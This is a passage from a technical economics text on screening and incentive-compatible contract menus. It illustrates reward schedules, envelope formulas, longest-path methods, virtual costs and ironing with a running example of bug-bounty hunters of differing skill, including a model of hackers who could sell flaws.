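The minimal schedule leaves hunters 1 and 2 indifferent between their own contracts and easier ones, and hunter 3 indifferent between working and refusing. If each broke the tie against the principal, hunter 1 would do the middle task, hunter 2 the easiest one, and hunter 3 nothing.

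The principal can break the ties by adding a small amount e at each step, so that the rewards are 18 + 3e, 14 + 2e and 6 + e. Every hunter then strictly prefers the intended contract, and the bill is 38 + 6e. Halving e would lower the bill and keep every preference strict. With infinitely divisible money, there is therefore no cheapest schedule that makes every preference strict, although the principal can get the bill as close to 38 as desired.

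Francetich and Schipper avoid this problem by assuming that contracts use whole numbers and costs do not. Suppose the three unit costs are 0.99, 1.99 and 2.99, and the principal can pay only in whole thousands. Hunter 3's task costs 5.98, which rounds up to 6. Moving up to the middle task costs hunter 2 an extra 7.96, which rounds up to 8, and moving up to the hardest task costs hunter 1 an extra 3.96, which rounds up to 4. The rewards are again 18, 14 and 6, but now hunters 1 and 2 each prefer their own contract to the next easier one by 0.04, and hunter 3 gains 0.02 from working. Francetich and Schipper call this extra surplus a round-up rent. The example depends on costs slightly below whole numbers, but the general point seems right for a programme that pays round sums to people whose costs are not round.

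The principal has to stick to the menu even within a single job. When hunter 1 takes the hardest contract, the principal learns that the task costs hunter 1 only 10 and may be tempted to pay 10 instead of 18. Ray notes that a customer who foresees such a move will hide their type from the start.

### Many workable reward lists or only one

The minimal schedule is the unique cheapest one, but other schedules also work. If the reward for the easiest task stays at 6, the allowed gaps between neighbouring rewards mean that the middle reward can be anywhere from 14 to 18, and the top reward can be 4 to 8 more than the middle one. The highest workable rewards are therefore 26, 18 and 6, which total 50.

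Kos and Messner derive both extremes for any set of types, with the payment to one type held fixed. The principal gets the cheapest list by making each type's IC condition against the next weaker type bind, and the most expensive by making each type's condition against the next better one bind. They also warn that a list between the two extremes may violate IC. For example, rewards of 26, 14 and 6 each fall within their own limits, but hunter 2 would get 6 from the hardest contract and only 2 from the middle one.

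This freedom comes from the gaps between types, and it shrinks as the gaps get smaller. Let a hunter with unit cost c have a task of difficulty 14 − 4c, which gives 10, 6 and 2 for unit costs of 1, 2 and 3. Now add more hunters at evenly spaced unit costs between 1 and 3, and keep the weakest hunter's reward at 6. The reward for the best hunter, who still does a task of difficulty 10, has these limits:

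| Number of types | Lowest workable reward | Highest workable reward |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 18 | 26 |
| 5 | 20 | 24 |
| 21 | 21.6 | 22.4 |
| 201 | 21.96 | 22.04 |

With a continuum of types, one at every unit cost from 1 to 3, the only workable reward is 22. The lowest reward rises as types are added because better hunters could take the contract meant for each new type between two others. A principal who models a varied crowd as three types may therefore underestimate the rent needed to sort the whole crowd finely.

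Two neighbouring hunters are enough to show why the limits close up. Let U(c) be the surplus of a hunter with unit cost c, and α(c) that hunter's task. A hunter with a slightly higher unit cost, c + h, could take the first hunter's contract, which would cost hα(c) more than it costs the first hunter. The first hunter could take the second one's contract and save hα(c + h). Since neither wants to switch,

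−hα(c) ≤ U(c + h) − U(c) ≤ −hα(c + h).

The difference in surplus between the two hunters must therefore lie in a range of width h[α(c) − α(c + h)]. For hunters 2 and 3, h is 1 and the tasks are 6 and 2, so the width is 4, which is the distance between 14 and 18. As h shrinks, the range narrows to a point wherever α has no jump, and the slope of U must be −α(c). Adding up these slopes gives the envelope formula,

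U(c) = U(c_max) + ∫ from c to c_max of α(s) ds,

where c_max is the weakest hunter's unit cost. For the best hunter in the example, the integral of 14 − 4s from 1 to 3 is 12. Adding the task's cost of 10 gives the reward of 22. If costs are not linear, the formula has the same form, with α(s) replaced by the rate at which the cost of type s's task rises with the type. The integral is the continuous counterpart of the sum in the closed form.

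Rewards enter the right-hand side of the envelope formula only through the weakest hunter's surplus. Two incentive-compatible menus with the same tasks can therefore differ only by a constant added to every hunter's reward, and so to every hunter's surplus. Economists call this payoff equivalence. Gitmez and Takala use the squeezing argument above to prove it for more general payoffs, and add that payments need not be unique when types are discrete. The principal with three hunters saves 12 by choosing the cheapest list of rewards instead of the most expensive, but a principal who faces a continuum of hunters can save only by lowering every reward by the same amount until the weakest hunter just breaks even.

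Older versions of the formula required the available choices to form a smooth, convex set, which a menu of a few separate contracts does not. *Envelope Theorems for Arbitrary Choice Sets* (Milgrom and Segal, 2002) removed that requirement by showing that, for any set of choices, the formula gives the slope of the best achievable payoff wherever that slope exists.

The envelope formula is necessary for IC but not sufficient. Suppose the principal assigns tasks in the wrong order, with difficulty 4c − 2, so that the best hunter gets a task of difficulty 2 and the weakest gets one of difficulty 10. If the weakest hunter breaks even, the formula gives rewards of 14 for the easiest task and 30 for the hardest. The best hunter nets 12 from the easiest task but could net 20 from the hardest. Every hunter's own contract is the worst one on this menu for that hunter. The slope condition holds at both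 best and worst choices, because small deviations make almost no difference in either case.

Sinander (2019), in *The converse envelope theorem*, shows that the envelope formula is equivalent to a first-order condition. Roughly, the condition is that no range of types could collectively gain or lose, to first order, if each type imitated a slightly different one. If single crossing also holds and tasks are in the right order, this local condition implies full IC. Sinander proves that this remains true when outcomes are not numbers on a scale, as when a seller offers buyers reports that differ in how informative they are.

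A continuum of types does not always fix the rewards either. In a simplified version of an example by Kos and Messner, hunters' specialities are spread along a line from 0 to 1, and a hunter's cost for a task is its distance from the hunter's speciality. The principal gives each hunter the task that matches their speciality, so nobody bears any cost. No hunter gains by switching tasks as long as no two rewards differ by more than the distance between their tasks. The hunter at 1 could therefore receive up to 1 more or up to 1 less than the hunter at 0. The envelope argument fails because each hunter's cost has a kink at the assigned task, so the slope that the formula relies on does not exist there.

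Gaps can matter even when part of the hidden information is continuous. Chung and Olszewski describe a principal who assigns an agent to one of two tasks. Task 1 costs the agent p, which can be any number between 0 and 1, and task 2 costs d × p, where the agent's ability d is 0, 1 or 2. The cost of task 1 minus the cost of task 2 takes every value between −1 and 1, so a single cut-off separates the agents who get task 1 from those who get task 2, and the difference in pay must equal that cut-off. If task 2 instead costs 2d + d × p, the difference in costs has a gap, because it lies between 0 and 1 for agents with d = 0 and is −2 or lower for everyone else. If the principal gives task 2 to agents with d = 0 and task 1 to the rest, the pay for task 1 can be anything from 2 below the pay for task 2 to equal to it.

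## When hunters cannot be ranked on one scale

The neighbour formula for the cheapest rewards assumes that a more skilled hunter can do the weakest hunter's task at no greater total cost. A large enough fixed cost breaks this assumption. With the $9,000 software licence, only hunter 1's reward had to rise, but with a $13,000 licence, another reward has to change too.

Hunter 1's total cost for the hardest task is now 23, so the principal must raise the reward from 18 to at least 23. But hunter 2 needs no licence and can do that task for 20, making a profit of 3 instead of the 2 that the middle contract brings at a reward of 14. To keep hunter 2 on the middle task, the principal must raise its reward to 15. Hunter 3 would still lose 3 on the middle task and stays with the easiest one at 6. The lowest workable rewards are therefore 23, 15 and 6, which total 44 instead of 38.

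When hunters can be ranked on one scale, a higher reward for a weaker hunter raises the rewards of the stronger ones, but in this example a higher reward for the strongest hunter raises hunter 2's. If the licence cost $18,000, hunter 3's reward would rise as well, and the cheapest rewards would be 28, 20 and 8.

Single crossing still holds between any two of the three tasks, because hunter 1 needs the same licence for each. It fails between refusing and working, because taking the easiest task rather than none costs 15 for hunter 1 and only 6 for hunter 3.

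### Rewards as longest paths

There is a method for finding the cheapest rewards that works for any costs. Draw a point for each type and one for the outside option, and connect the points with arrows. The arrow from type k to type j has the weight

C_j(α_j) − C_j(α_k),

which is the extra cost that type j bears by doing its own task instead of type k's. The IC condition of type j against type k then says that r_j must be at least r_k plus this weight. The arrow from the outside option to type j has the weight C_j(α_j), because refusing amounts to a contract with no task and no reward. With the $13,000 licence, the weights are:

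| Arrow from | To hunter 1 | To hunter 2 | To hunter 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside option | 23 | 12 | 6 |
| Hunter 1 | – | −8 | −24 |
| Hunter 2 | 4 | – | −12 |
| Hunter 3 | 8 | 8 | – |

The minimal reward for type j is the length of the longest path from the outside option to j, where the length of a path is the sum of its weights. No workable reward can be lower, since adding up the conditions along any path cancels the rewards in between and leaves r_j at least as large as the path's length. If the principal pays every type the length of its longest path, all the conditions hold. The longest path to k, extended by the arrow from k to j, is itself a path to j, so r_j is at least r_k plus the weight of that arrow. (The extended path may visit j twice, but cutting out the loop does not shorten it as long as no loop has a positive length.)

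In the table, the longest path to hunter 1 is the direct arrow, with length 23. The longest path to hunter 2 goes through hunter 1 and has length 23 − 8 = 15, compared with 14 for the path through hunter 3 and 12 for the direct arrow. The longest path to hunter 3 is the direct arrow, with length 6.

Rochet and Stole also give a way to compute the answer without listing every path, though they apply the method to a seller and work with surpluses instead of payments. In the bounty problem, the principal starts by setting each reward equal to the hunter's cost. In each round, the principal raises each reward just enough to satisfy every arrow, given the rewards from the previous round, and stops when the rewards no longer change. With the licence, the rewards go from 23, 12 and 6 to 23, 15 and 6. Without it, they go from 10, 12 and 6 to 16, 14 and 6, and then to 18, 14 and 6. With J types, the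 principal needs at most J − 1 rounds of increases.

When single crossing holds and stronger hunters can do the weakest hunter's task more cheaply, the longest path to type j starts with the weakest type and goes up through every type to j, and the neighbour formula gives its length. Adding a skipped type never shortens a path, for the same reason that the conditions between neighbours imply all the others. Going up to a stronger type and back down does not lengthen the path, since the harder task adds less to the stronger type's cost than the weaker type saves by avoiding it. The licence changes only the start of the path. The usual path to hunter 1 still has length 18, but the direct arrow now has length 23.

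### Why there is only one cheapest list

The earlier proof that the cheapest rewards are unique started with the weakest type and worked up. Another proof works without a ranking by comparing two reward lists type by type.

Let s and t be two workable lists for the same tasks, and let m_j be the lower of s_j and t_j. If m_j equals s_j, then for any other type k,

m_j = s_j ≥ s_k + C_j(α_j) − C_j(α_k) ≥ m_k + C_j(α_j) − C_j(α_k).

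The same holds with t in place of s. Each m_j also covers type j's cost, because both s_j and t_j do. So the list m is workable. In the licence example, the rewards 24, 16 and 8 are workable, and so are 23, 17 and 6. Taking the lower reward for each hunter gives 23, 16 and 6, which is also workable.

For each of the J types, some workable list pays that type as little as any workable list can. Taking the lowest reward for each type across these J lists gives a workable list that pays no type more than any other workable list does. Any different workable list pays some type more and no type less, so its expected bill is higher.

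### Which tasks any rewards can support

A loop of arrows with a positive length would make the rewards grow without limit. This happens in the earlier example without a licence, where hunter 1 has a task of difficulty 4 and hunter 2 has one of difficulty 6. If hunter 2 gets 12, hunter 1 needs 10, so hunter 2 needs 14, then hunter 1 needs 12, and so on.

The length of a loop is the total cost when each type in the loop does its own task, minus the total cost when each does the task of the type before it. Any reshuffling of tasks among types consists of one or more such loops. Workable rewards therefore exist exactly when no reshuffling of the tasks, with one hunter of each type, would lower the total cost. Jean-Charles Rochet proved the general result in *A necessary and sufficient condition for rationalizability in a quasilinear context* (1987). In the example, the hunters' own tasks cost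 4 + 12 = 16, but swapping them would lower the total to 6 + 8 = 14, so no workable rewards exist.

If hunters differ in one skill and single crossing holds, the condition only requires that better hunters get tasks at least as hard, which the principal can check by comparing pairs. When there is no ranking, comparing pairs is not enough. Suppose hunters A, B and C have the following costs for three jobs, and the principal wants A to do the web job, B the hardware job and C the mobile job:

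| | Web | Hardware | Mobile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunter A | 5 | 4 | 7 |
| Hunter B | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Hunter C | 4 | 7 | 5 |

The intended jobs cost 15 in total. If any two hunters swap jobs, their combined cost rises from 10 to 11. But if A does the hardware job, B the mobile job and C the web job, the total falls to 12, so no rewards can keep all three hunters on their intended jobs.

In *Characterization of Revenue Equivalence*, Heydenreich, Müller and colleagues (2009) used such a graph to prove that the tasks fix the rewards up to a constant exactly when, for every pair of hunters, the lower and upper limits on the difference between their rewards coincide. In the running example without the licence, the longest path from hunter 3 to hunter 1 has length 12 and the longest path back has length −20, so r_1 − r_3 must be between 12 and 20.

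Their condition applies to one assignment at a time, and even with the same people, some assignments may fix the payments while others do not. In one of their examples, a supplier divides one unit of a good among retailers, each of which privately knows its demand and loses one dollar for each dollar's worth of unmet demand. If the supplier always gives one retailer exactly what it asks for, the supplier can pay that retailer either nothing or 1 − t when it asks for an amount t. The retailer has no reason to lie under either scheme, and the difference between the two payments varies with t. If the supplier instead divides the whole unit in proportion to the stated demands, the payments are unique up to a constant.

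### Outside options that differ by type

A fixed cost that a hunter can avoid by refusing has the same effect on rewards as a better alternative. Whether hunter 1 needs a $13,000 licence or has another job that would bring a surplus of $13,000, the principal must pay at least 23 for the hardest task. In general, if type j can earn a surplus of b_j elsewhere, its IR condition becomes

r_j − C_j(α_j) ≥ b_j,

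and the arrow from the outside option to type j has the weight C_j(α_j) + b_j. The rest of the method stays the same.

The hunter who only just accepts may then be in the middle of the ranking. Suppose hunters 1, 2 and 3 can earn 9, 8 and 0 elsewhere, and nobody needs a licence. Hunter 2 accepts the middle task only if it pays at least 20. At that price, hunter 1 could do the middle task for a profit of 14, so the hardest task must pay 24 to match it. Hunter 3 could do the middle task for a profit of 2, so the easiest task must pay 8. Compared with what they could earn elsewhere, hunter 1 gains 5, hunter 2 gains nothing and hunter 3 gains 2.

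Lewis and Sappington studied this kind of problem in 1989, and Krähmer and Strausz found that the upward conditions matter in that setting. With the best menu, a single critical type gets no more than its alternative would give it, and types with higher costs do more work than is efficient. Jullien (2000), in *Participation constraints in adverse selection models*, shows that when outside options depend on type, the rent need not rise steadily with skill, and the principal may give types in the middle no rent or exclude them.

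### Hackers who could exploit or sell the flaw

In a security programme, a hunter who finds a flaw may be able to exploit it or sell it. Suppose a broker would pay 25 for the result of the hardest task, but only to hunter 1. The principal must then pay 25 for that task to match the offer. Hunter 2 has no buyer but could now make a profit of 5 by doing the hardest task and reporting the result, so the middle task must pay 17. The broker's offer therefore raises hunter 1's reward by 7 and hunter 2's by 3.

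Zhou and Hui model this threat in *Crowdsourcing from Hackers* (*Management Science*, August 2026). A firm and a crowd of hackers search for a single flaw, and searching harder raises one's chance of finding it first. If a hacker misuses the flaw, the firm loses λ. All hackers have the same search costs but differ in v, the value they would get from misuse. The firm offers every hacker the same reward, r. A hacker who finds the flaw has already borne the search cost, and so reports it if r is at least v and misuses it otherwise.

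The reward sorts hackers into three groups:

- **Cooperative** hackers would gain so little from misuse that they would not search without a programme. The reward brings them in.
- **Coopetitive** hackers would have attacked the firm, but the reward is at least as much as they would get from misuse, so they report.
- **Competitive** hackers would gain more than r from misuse and attack anyway.

The programme can help the firm by getting outsiders to do some of the searching, if they search more cheaply than the firm does. It also turns some attackers into reporters, which can make it worthwhile even if the hackers are inefficient. Suppose n hackers would gain v from misuse and would attack without a programme, and N hackers in total would gain v or less. Zhou and Hui show that a programme pays for itself if nλ ≥ Nv, whatever the search costs. Roughly, this means that the losses the firm avoids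 from the n attackers are at least as large as the rewards it might have to pay to all N hackers.

In one numerical example, 20 coopetitive hackers would each gain $150,000 from misuse, while the firm would lose $210,000. The condition holds for N up to 28, which allows for eight cooperative hackers as well. With more hackers, a programme might still pay for itself, but the condition no longer guarantees it.

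Cooperative hackers hold the reward down because the firm has to offer them the same amount as the attackers it is trying to win over. The firm would gain by paying any one attacker an amount between v and λ, but a reward that high also attracts many hackers who posed no threat. Zhou and Hui suggest that this helps explain why firms underpay. They cite Uber, which paid $100,000 to a hacker who was extorting it, although the highest reward listed in its public programme was $10,000.

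More participants can therefore lower the firm's best reward. When a few attackers would gain a lot from misuse and hackers search efficiently, the firm at first pays just enough to win those attackers over. As the number of cooperative hackers grows, the firm cuts the reward and stops trying to win over the attackers. It later raises the reward again to encourage more searching, but never above the original level. If the firm searches much more efficiently than the hackers, the reward can drop straight to zero. If misuse is worth little and the firm searches inefficiently, the reward rises with the number of hackers, as it does in ordinary crowdsourcing. Zhou and Hui also find that the firm's reward is never higher than the one that would be best for society, and may be lower, because the firm ignores the hackers' gains.

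A promise not to sue good-faith testers can change hackers' outside options. Zhou and Hui find that such a promise lets the firm offer a lower reward if people who misuse flaws still face legal risk for their testing. If the promise also protects attackers, it may leave the firm worse off.

They suggest that a firm could reduce payments to hackers who pose no threat by offering different rewards for different work. Apple, for example, has paid at most half the maximum for a basic proof of concept without a working exploit. The main model has no such menu and does not let hackers differ in skill. A full theory of bug bounties would need to let skill and the value of misuse vary together, since the most skilled hunters may also have the highest-paying buyers.

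### Several kinds of skill

A hunter may be good at testing websites and poor at testing hardware. Suppose a unit of web testing costs hunter A $1,000 and a unit of hardware testing costs A $3,000, while either costs hunter B $2,000. The hunter who earns a rent depends on the tasks:

| A's task | B's task | Cheapest rewards for A and B | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 web | 4 web and 2 hardware | 8 and 12 | A earns 2 |
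| 6 web | 6 hardware | 6 and 12 | None |
| 2 web and 4 hardware | 6 hardware | 14 and 14 | B earns 2 |

In the top row, A could do B's task for 10 and must get a profit of 2 to turn it down. In the bottom row, B could do A's task for 12, while A needs 14. In the middle row, each hunter specialises, and neither wants the other's contract even if the principal pays each one exactly its cost, so hidden skill costs the principal nothing.

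Rochet and Stole argue that the difficulty comes from the lack of a fixed order among the types, not from the number of skills. One can always number a finite set of types from 1 to J, but single crossing may not hold for that numbering. When it does hold, the principal knows which conditions will bind before choosing any tasks, and can write the rents as one formula. Without a fixed order, the longest paths depend on the tasks and often connect types that are not neighbours. The principal can still calculate the cheapest rewards for any given tasks, but choosing the best tasks becomes much harder.

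One example is a seller of two goods who faces two kinds of customer. Sometimes the best menu resembles the one-skill case, and one kind of customer gets a rent. Sometimes the customers' tastes differ so much that the seller can give each kind the efficient bundle and keep the whole gain from trade. In intermediate cases, the seller leaves neither kind a rent but has to distort one kind's bundle so that the other does not choose it.

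A single hidden characteristic can cause similar trouble if it helps with one part of the work and hurts with another. Schottmüller (2011), in *Adverse Selection Without Single Crossing*, describes an airline with three kinds of passenger. Business travellers care a great deal about basic comforts such as legroom, while luxury travellers care less about these and more about fine wine and personal service. If the airline checks only that no traveller would switch to a neighbouring class, it will charge much more for business class than for economy, because business travellers value basic comforts so highly. A luxury traveller may then prefer economy to first class, so the airline has to cut the first-class price.

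When types vary continuously in several characteristics, the usual two-step method of finding the rents and then choosing the tasks breaks down. Rochet and Choné (1998), in *Ironing, Sweeping, and Multidimensional Screening*, show that the rents can be calculated along infinitely many routes through the set of types, and that an arbitrary assignment of products to types may not be workable. They also find that the seller usually gives some buyers of different types the same product, which economists call bunching. With one characteristic, bunching happens mainly when the distribution of types is irregular, but with several it happens even when the distribution is very regular, because keeping every buyer willing to buy conflicts with the conditions that stop buyers from choosing one another's products. In one of their examples, the best menu offers a full range of high-quality products but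 only a limited choice of low-quality ones. The equivalent bounty menu would have specialised contracts for strong hunters and a few general ones for everyone else.

Dodds (2022) recovers some of the shortcut in *Incentive Compatibility in Multidimensional Screening* by assuming that no two types make the same trade-offs at any given choice, and that trade-offs change smoothly with type. For smooth assignments, it is then enough to check that each person's choice is locally best, that no two types make the same choice, and that everyone prefers their own choice to those of the types at the edge of the set of types. Dodds applies the results to taxes for American couples and finds that the best tax system bunches many of them at the same choices, especially those with the lowest incomes.

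## How hard a task to set for each type

The best list of tasks depends on how many hunters there are of each type, although the cheapest rewards for a given list do not. If the principal sets a weak hunter a harder task, it must also raise the pay of every more skilled hunter, so the extra work is less likely to be worth paying for when skilled hunters are common.

Let v(α) be what a completed task of difficulty α is worth to the principal, in money. Assume that the worth of one hunter's work does not depend on what the other hunters do, as when each tests a different component. The principal's average payoff per hunter is then

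Σ_j f_j [v(α_j) − r_j].

### Virtual cost

For any tasks it picks, the principal will pay the minimal schedule, in which type m's task adds C_m(α_m) − C_{m−1}(α_m) to the rent of every type better than m. Those types make up a share F_{m−1} = f_1 + … + f_{m−1} of the population, so the average rent per hunter is

Σ_m F_{m−1} [C_m(α_m) − C_{m−1}(α_m)].

Each term in this sum depends on only one task. The principal can add it to the cost of that task, and the average payoff becomes

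Σ_j f_j [v(α_j) − K_j(α_j)], where K_j(α) = C_j(α) + (F_{j−1}/f_j)[C_j(α) − C_{j−1}(α)].

K_j is type j's virtual cost, which is its own cost of the task plus the rent the principal must pay better types because of that task. The fraction F_{j−1}/f_j is the number of better hunters for each hunter of type j. Nobody is better than type 1, so its virtual cost is its own cost.

The principal can now choose each task α_j separately to maximize v(α_j) − K_j(α_j). If the resulting tasks are in order of skill, as IC requires, the problem is solved. In *Lecture Slides*, for a course at MIT, Holmstrom (2016) describes each as the task the principal would choose for a hunter whose skill was visible and whose actual cost was K_j.

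### Three hunters again

This example keeps the unit costs of 1, 2 and 3 and one hunter of each type, with money in thousands of dollars, but the principal now chooses the tasks. Suppose v(α) = 12α − α²/2. Extra difficulty is then worth about 12 per unit at first, 1 less with each further unit, and nothing beyond difficulty 12.

If the principal could see the types, it would raise each task until the last bit of difficulty was worth just what it cost the hunter. That happens where 12 − α equals the unit cost, so the tasks would be 11, 10 and 9. With hidden types, the principal uses virtual unit costs instead:

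- hunter 1: 1
- hunter 2: 2 + 1 × (2 − 1) = 3
- hunter 3: 3 + 2 × (3 − 2) = 5

The best tasks are then 11, 9 and 7, and the minimal rewards for them are 27, 25 and 21.

| | Tasks for hunters 1, 2, 3 | Rewards | Total rent | Principal's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Types visible | 11, 10, 9 | 11, 20, 27 | 0 | 151 |
| Types hidden, same tasks | 11, 10, 9 | 30, 29, 27 | 28 | 123 |
| Types hidden, best tasks | 11, 9, 7 | 27, 25, 21 | 23 | 125.5 |

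If the principal can't observe the hunters' skill but sets the same tasks it would if it could, it loses 28. Setting easier tasks for hunters 2 and 3 recovers only 2.5 of that.

The tasks 10, 6 and 2 from the running example would be best, for example, for a principal who values a task of difficulty α at 6α − α²/4, if the three types are equally common. If that principal could see each hunter's type, the best tasks would be 10, 8 and 6.

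### Why weaker hunters get easier tasks

If the principal starts from the tasks for visible types and cuts hunter 3's task from 9 to 8, it loses 3.5 in value and saves 3 on hunter 3's cost, a net loss of 0.5 on that hunter. But it also pays hunters 1 and 2 each 1 less in rent, so it is 1.5 better off overall. Another cut, from 8 to 7, gains 0.5, and a cut from 7 to 6 would lose 0.5.

A small first cut in difficulty is always worthwhile. At difficulty 9, the last bit of work is worth almost exactly what it costs, so cutting difficulty by a small amount e loses only e²/2 but saves 2e in rent. Laffont and Martimort (2001) use this argument in *The Theory of Incentives I* for a principal facing two types. They find that the efficient type does the same work as under full information, while the inefficient type does less. Hunter 1's task stays at 11 because no other hunter's rent depends on it.

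The easier tasks reduce the joint gain of the principal and the hunters by 2.5, while the hunters' rents fall by 5. Laffont and Martimort point out that the loss in joint gain does not justify intervention on efficiency grounds, because a well-meaning regulator could not see the hunters' types either. A regulator might still want to divide the gains differently.

How far each type's task falls below the efficient level depends on the mix of hunters. With equal shares, type 3's task falls by 2 and type 2's by 1, which fits the claim in Holmstrom's slides that the weakest types' tasks fall furthest. But if 50% of hunters are type 1, 20% type 2 and 30% type 3, type 2's task falls by 2.5 and type 3's by about 2.3.

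When few hunters are experts, the tasks for less skilled hunters need only small cuts. Suppose the three types, from most to least skilled, make up 10%, 30% and 60% of the hunters, roughly the pyramid that HackerOne's co-founder described. The best tasks are then 11, 9.67 and 8.33, close to what they would be if the principal could see each hunter's type. The principal has to estimate these shares, but a bad estimate does little harm in this example. If it wrongly assumed equal shares and offered tasks of 11, 9 and 7, it would earn 40.3 per hunter instead of 40.9.

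The downward distortion can disappear if hunters decide whether to improve their skills after seeing the menu. In *Contracting for Information* (Wang 2026), a principal hires a researcher who can secretly invest in tools or training that make a low cost more likely, and who learns the cost only after investing.

In a bounty version, suppose a hunter's unit cost will turn out to be 1 or 2, and a course costing 5 raises the chance of the lower cost from 1/4 to 3/4. The hunter takes the course only if the low-cost type earns at least 10 more than the high-cost type. Without this requirement, and with the chance of the lower cost at 3/4, the principal would cut the high-cost type's task from 10 to 7 to reduce the low-cost type's rent. With the requirement, the principal must pay a rent of 10 anyway, which is exactly the rent that a task of 10 for the high-cost type creates, so cutting the task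 saves nothing. Both types therefore get the tasks they would get if the principal could see their costs. The principal also earns slightly more by inducing the hunter to take the course than by discouraging it, 50.4 against 50.2.

### When to leave the weakest hunters out

When weak hunters are rarer, more of the rent paid to better hunters counts against each weak hunter's task. Hunter 3's virtual unit cost is 3 + (1 − f_3)/f_3, where f_3 is type 3's share of all hunters. It is 5 when the share is a third and 7 when the share is a fifth, which lowers the best task to 5. At a tenth it reaches 12, which equals the value of the first bit of difficulty, so the principal does best to offer type 3 nothing. If the principal could observe skill, a type 3 hunter would bring a gain of 40.5.

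Suppose the other 90% are split evenly between types 1 and 2. Their tasks stay at 11 and 9, but type 1's reward falls from 27 to 20 and type 2's from 25 to 18. Type 2 is now the weakest type the principal serves, so it earns no rent.

Laffont and Martimort show that, with two types, the principal should exclude the weaker one when the rent its task creates costs more, on average, than the work brings in. They also show that the principal should never exclude it if the value per unit of work grows without limit as the task shrinks to zero. That result fails if the hunters have a fixed cost or a valuable alternative. In the example with equal shares, suppose each hunter could earn 30 elsewhere, so that every reward must rise by 30. Hunter 3's task of 7 brings a gain of 38.5 and creates rents of 14, which leaves 24.5, less than the extra 30. The principal therefore excludes hunter 3, although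 it would have hired that hunter at a profit of 10.5 if types were visible.

### When several types share one contract

Choosing each task separately can produce a list of tasks that no rewards can support. Suppose 50% of hunters are type 1 (the experts), 10% are type 2 and 40% are type 3. Every extra unit in type 2's task adds 1 to each expert's rent, and there are five experts for each type 2 hunter, so type 2's virtual unit cost is 2 + 5 = 7. Type 3's is 3 + 0.6/0.4 = 4.5. The separate choices would be 11, 5 and 7.5, which gives type 3 a harder task than type 2.

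The best workable menu gives hunters 2 and 3 the same contract. Its task is the one for their average virtual unit cost, weighted by their shares:

(0.1 × 7 + 0.4 × 4.5)/0.5 = 5.

The shared task has difficulty 7 and pays 21, and hunter 1 does a task of difficulty 11 for 25.

We can see why the average is right by replacing both virtual costs with 5. This changes the principal's average payoff by 0.1 × 2 × α_2 − 0.4 × 0.5 × α_3 = 0.2 × (α_2 − α_3). Tasks in the right order have α_2 ≥ α_3, so the altered payoff is at least as high as the true one, and the two are the same when the tasks are equal. The best choice in the altered problem has equal tasks, so no workable list can beat it in the true problem.

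Economists call this repair ironing. Myerson introduced the general method in *Optimal Auction Design* (1981), for a seller who ranks bidders by a similar adjusted value. For bounties with linear costs, the principal can apply it to any number of types by drawing a graph:

1. Put the types in order of skill and add up their shares along the horizontal axis.
2. On the vertical axis, add up share times virtual unit cost. The slope between neighbouring points is then a type's virtual unit cost.
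3. Stretch a string underneath the points, from the first to the last. Wherever the string skips a point, the types on either side of that point share a contract, and the slope of the string is their common virtual cost.

In the example, the points are (0, 0), (0.5, 0.5), (0.6, 1.2) and (1, 3). The string runs straight from (0.5, 0.5) to (1, 3), with a slope of 5, and passes below the third point.

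Wang proves that the method works for any finite number of cost types, and that the average virtual cost of a group is higher than the actual cost of every member, unless the group contains the best type. The best type never has to join a group. Holmstrom notes that sharing a task within a group leaves the tasks outside it unchanged, so hunter 1's task is still 11. The method assumes that costs are proportional to difficulty or to some measure of the work. *Ironing without control* (Toikka 2011) extends it to principal-agent problems in which the payoff net of virtual cost is any concave function of the task.

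The principal needs to use ironing only for certain mixes of hunters. If unit costs are evenly spaced, virtual costs rise with unit costs whenever the square of each type's share is at least the product of its neighbours' shares, a condition called log-concavity. Roughly, the shares may rise to one peak and then fall, but a pool of mostly professionals and beginners, with few hunters in between, violates the condition.

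Hidden effort is another reason to give several types the same contract. Martimort, Poudou and Thomas (2025), in *Optimal Contracts under Moral Hazard, Adverse Selection and Limited Liability*, study a seller whose cost and effort are both hidden and whose losses are limited. They find that distortions are smaller than in pure screening and that the least efficient types may share a contract.

### How much a short menu costs

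A principal may also want fewer contracts than types to keep the bounty table short. With the three equally common hunters and v(α) = 12α − α²/2, the best single contract pays 27 for a task of difficulty 9, and all three hunters take it. The principal earns 121.5, compared with 124.5 from the best two contracts and 125.5 from three. So most of the payoff comes from offering one well-chosen task, and sorting the hunters by skill adds little.

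Bergemann, Shen and colleagues find a similar pattern in *Mechanism Design with Limited Information* for a seller facing a continuum of buyers. When buyers' tastes are spread evenly, the best single product earns 8/9 of the profit from a full range, two products earn 96% and three earn 98%. More generally, the largest possible loss from offering only n products shrinks in proportion to 1/n². A short menu also reaches fewer buyers. With one product, the seller serves only the keenest third, while a full range would serve the keenest half.

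Without such assumptions the guarantee is much weaker. *Two-Sided Screening in Quality-Differentiated Markets* (2026) proves that if a platform's best menu has n qualities, the best menu with only m of them earns at least m/n of the full menu's profit. Some markets come arbitrarily close to that minimum.

### Whole numbers and round sums

In the linear example, each type has exactly one best task if difficulty can be any number and each extra unit is worth less than the one before. Francetich and Schipper show in *Discrete Screening* that when tasks and payments must be whole numbers, a type may have two best tasks, but never more, and the two must be adjacent.

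Each extra unit of task difficulty brings a smaller gain, after virtual cost, than the one before, so at most one unit can bring a gain of exactly zero. If there is such a unit, the principal does equally well with or without it, so there are two best tasks. Otherwise there is only one.

Take v(α) = 12α − α²/2 again, but let the shares be 25%, 50% and 25%. Hunter 2's virtual unit cost is then 2.5, which points to a task of 9.5. The tenth unit of difficulty is worth 2.5, exactly its virtual cost, so 9 and 10 are equally good:

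| Tasks for hunters 1, 2, 3 | Rewards | Principal's average payoff per hunter |
|---|---|---|
| 11, 9, 6 | 26, 24, 18 | 42.125 |
| 11, 10, 6 | 27, 26, 18 | 42.125 |

Each row gives the only cheapest set of rewards for its tasks. This remains true when payments are rounded to whole numbers, because each condition has a single lowest whole number that satisfies it. But two principals with the same information could post different tables, and hunter 1 would earn 1 more under the second. If unit costs are slightly below whole numbers, hunter 2 earns a larger round-up rent under the second table and also prefers it. Francetich and Schipper prove that a hunter in this position always prefers the harder task.

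A small change in the principal's estimate of the shares changes the virtual cost and breaks these ties, except for the best type, whose virtual cost does not depend on the shares. Francetich and Schipper rule out ties for that type by assuming that the value of an extra unit is never a whole number.

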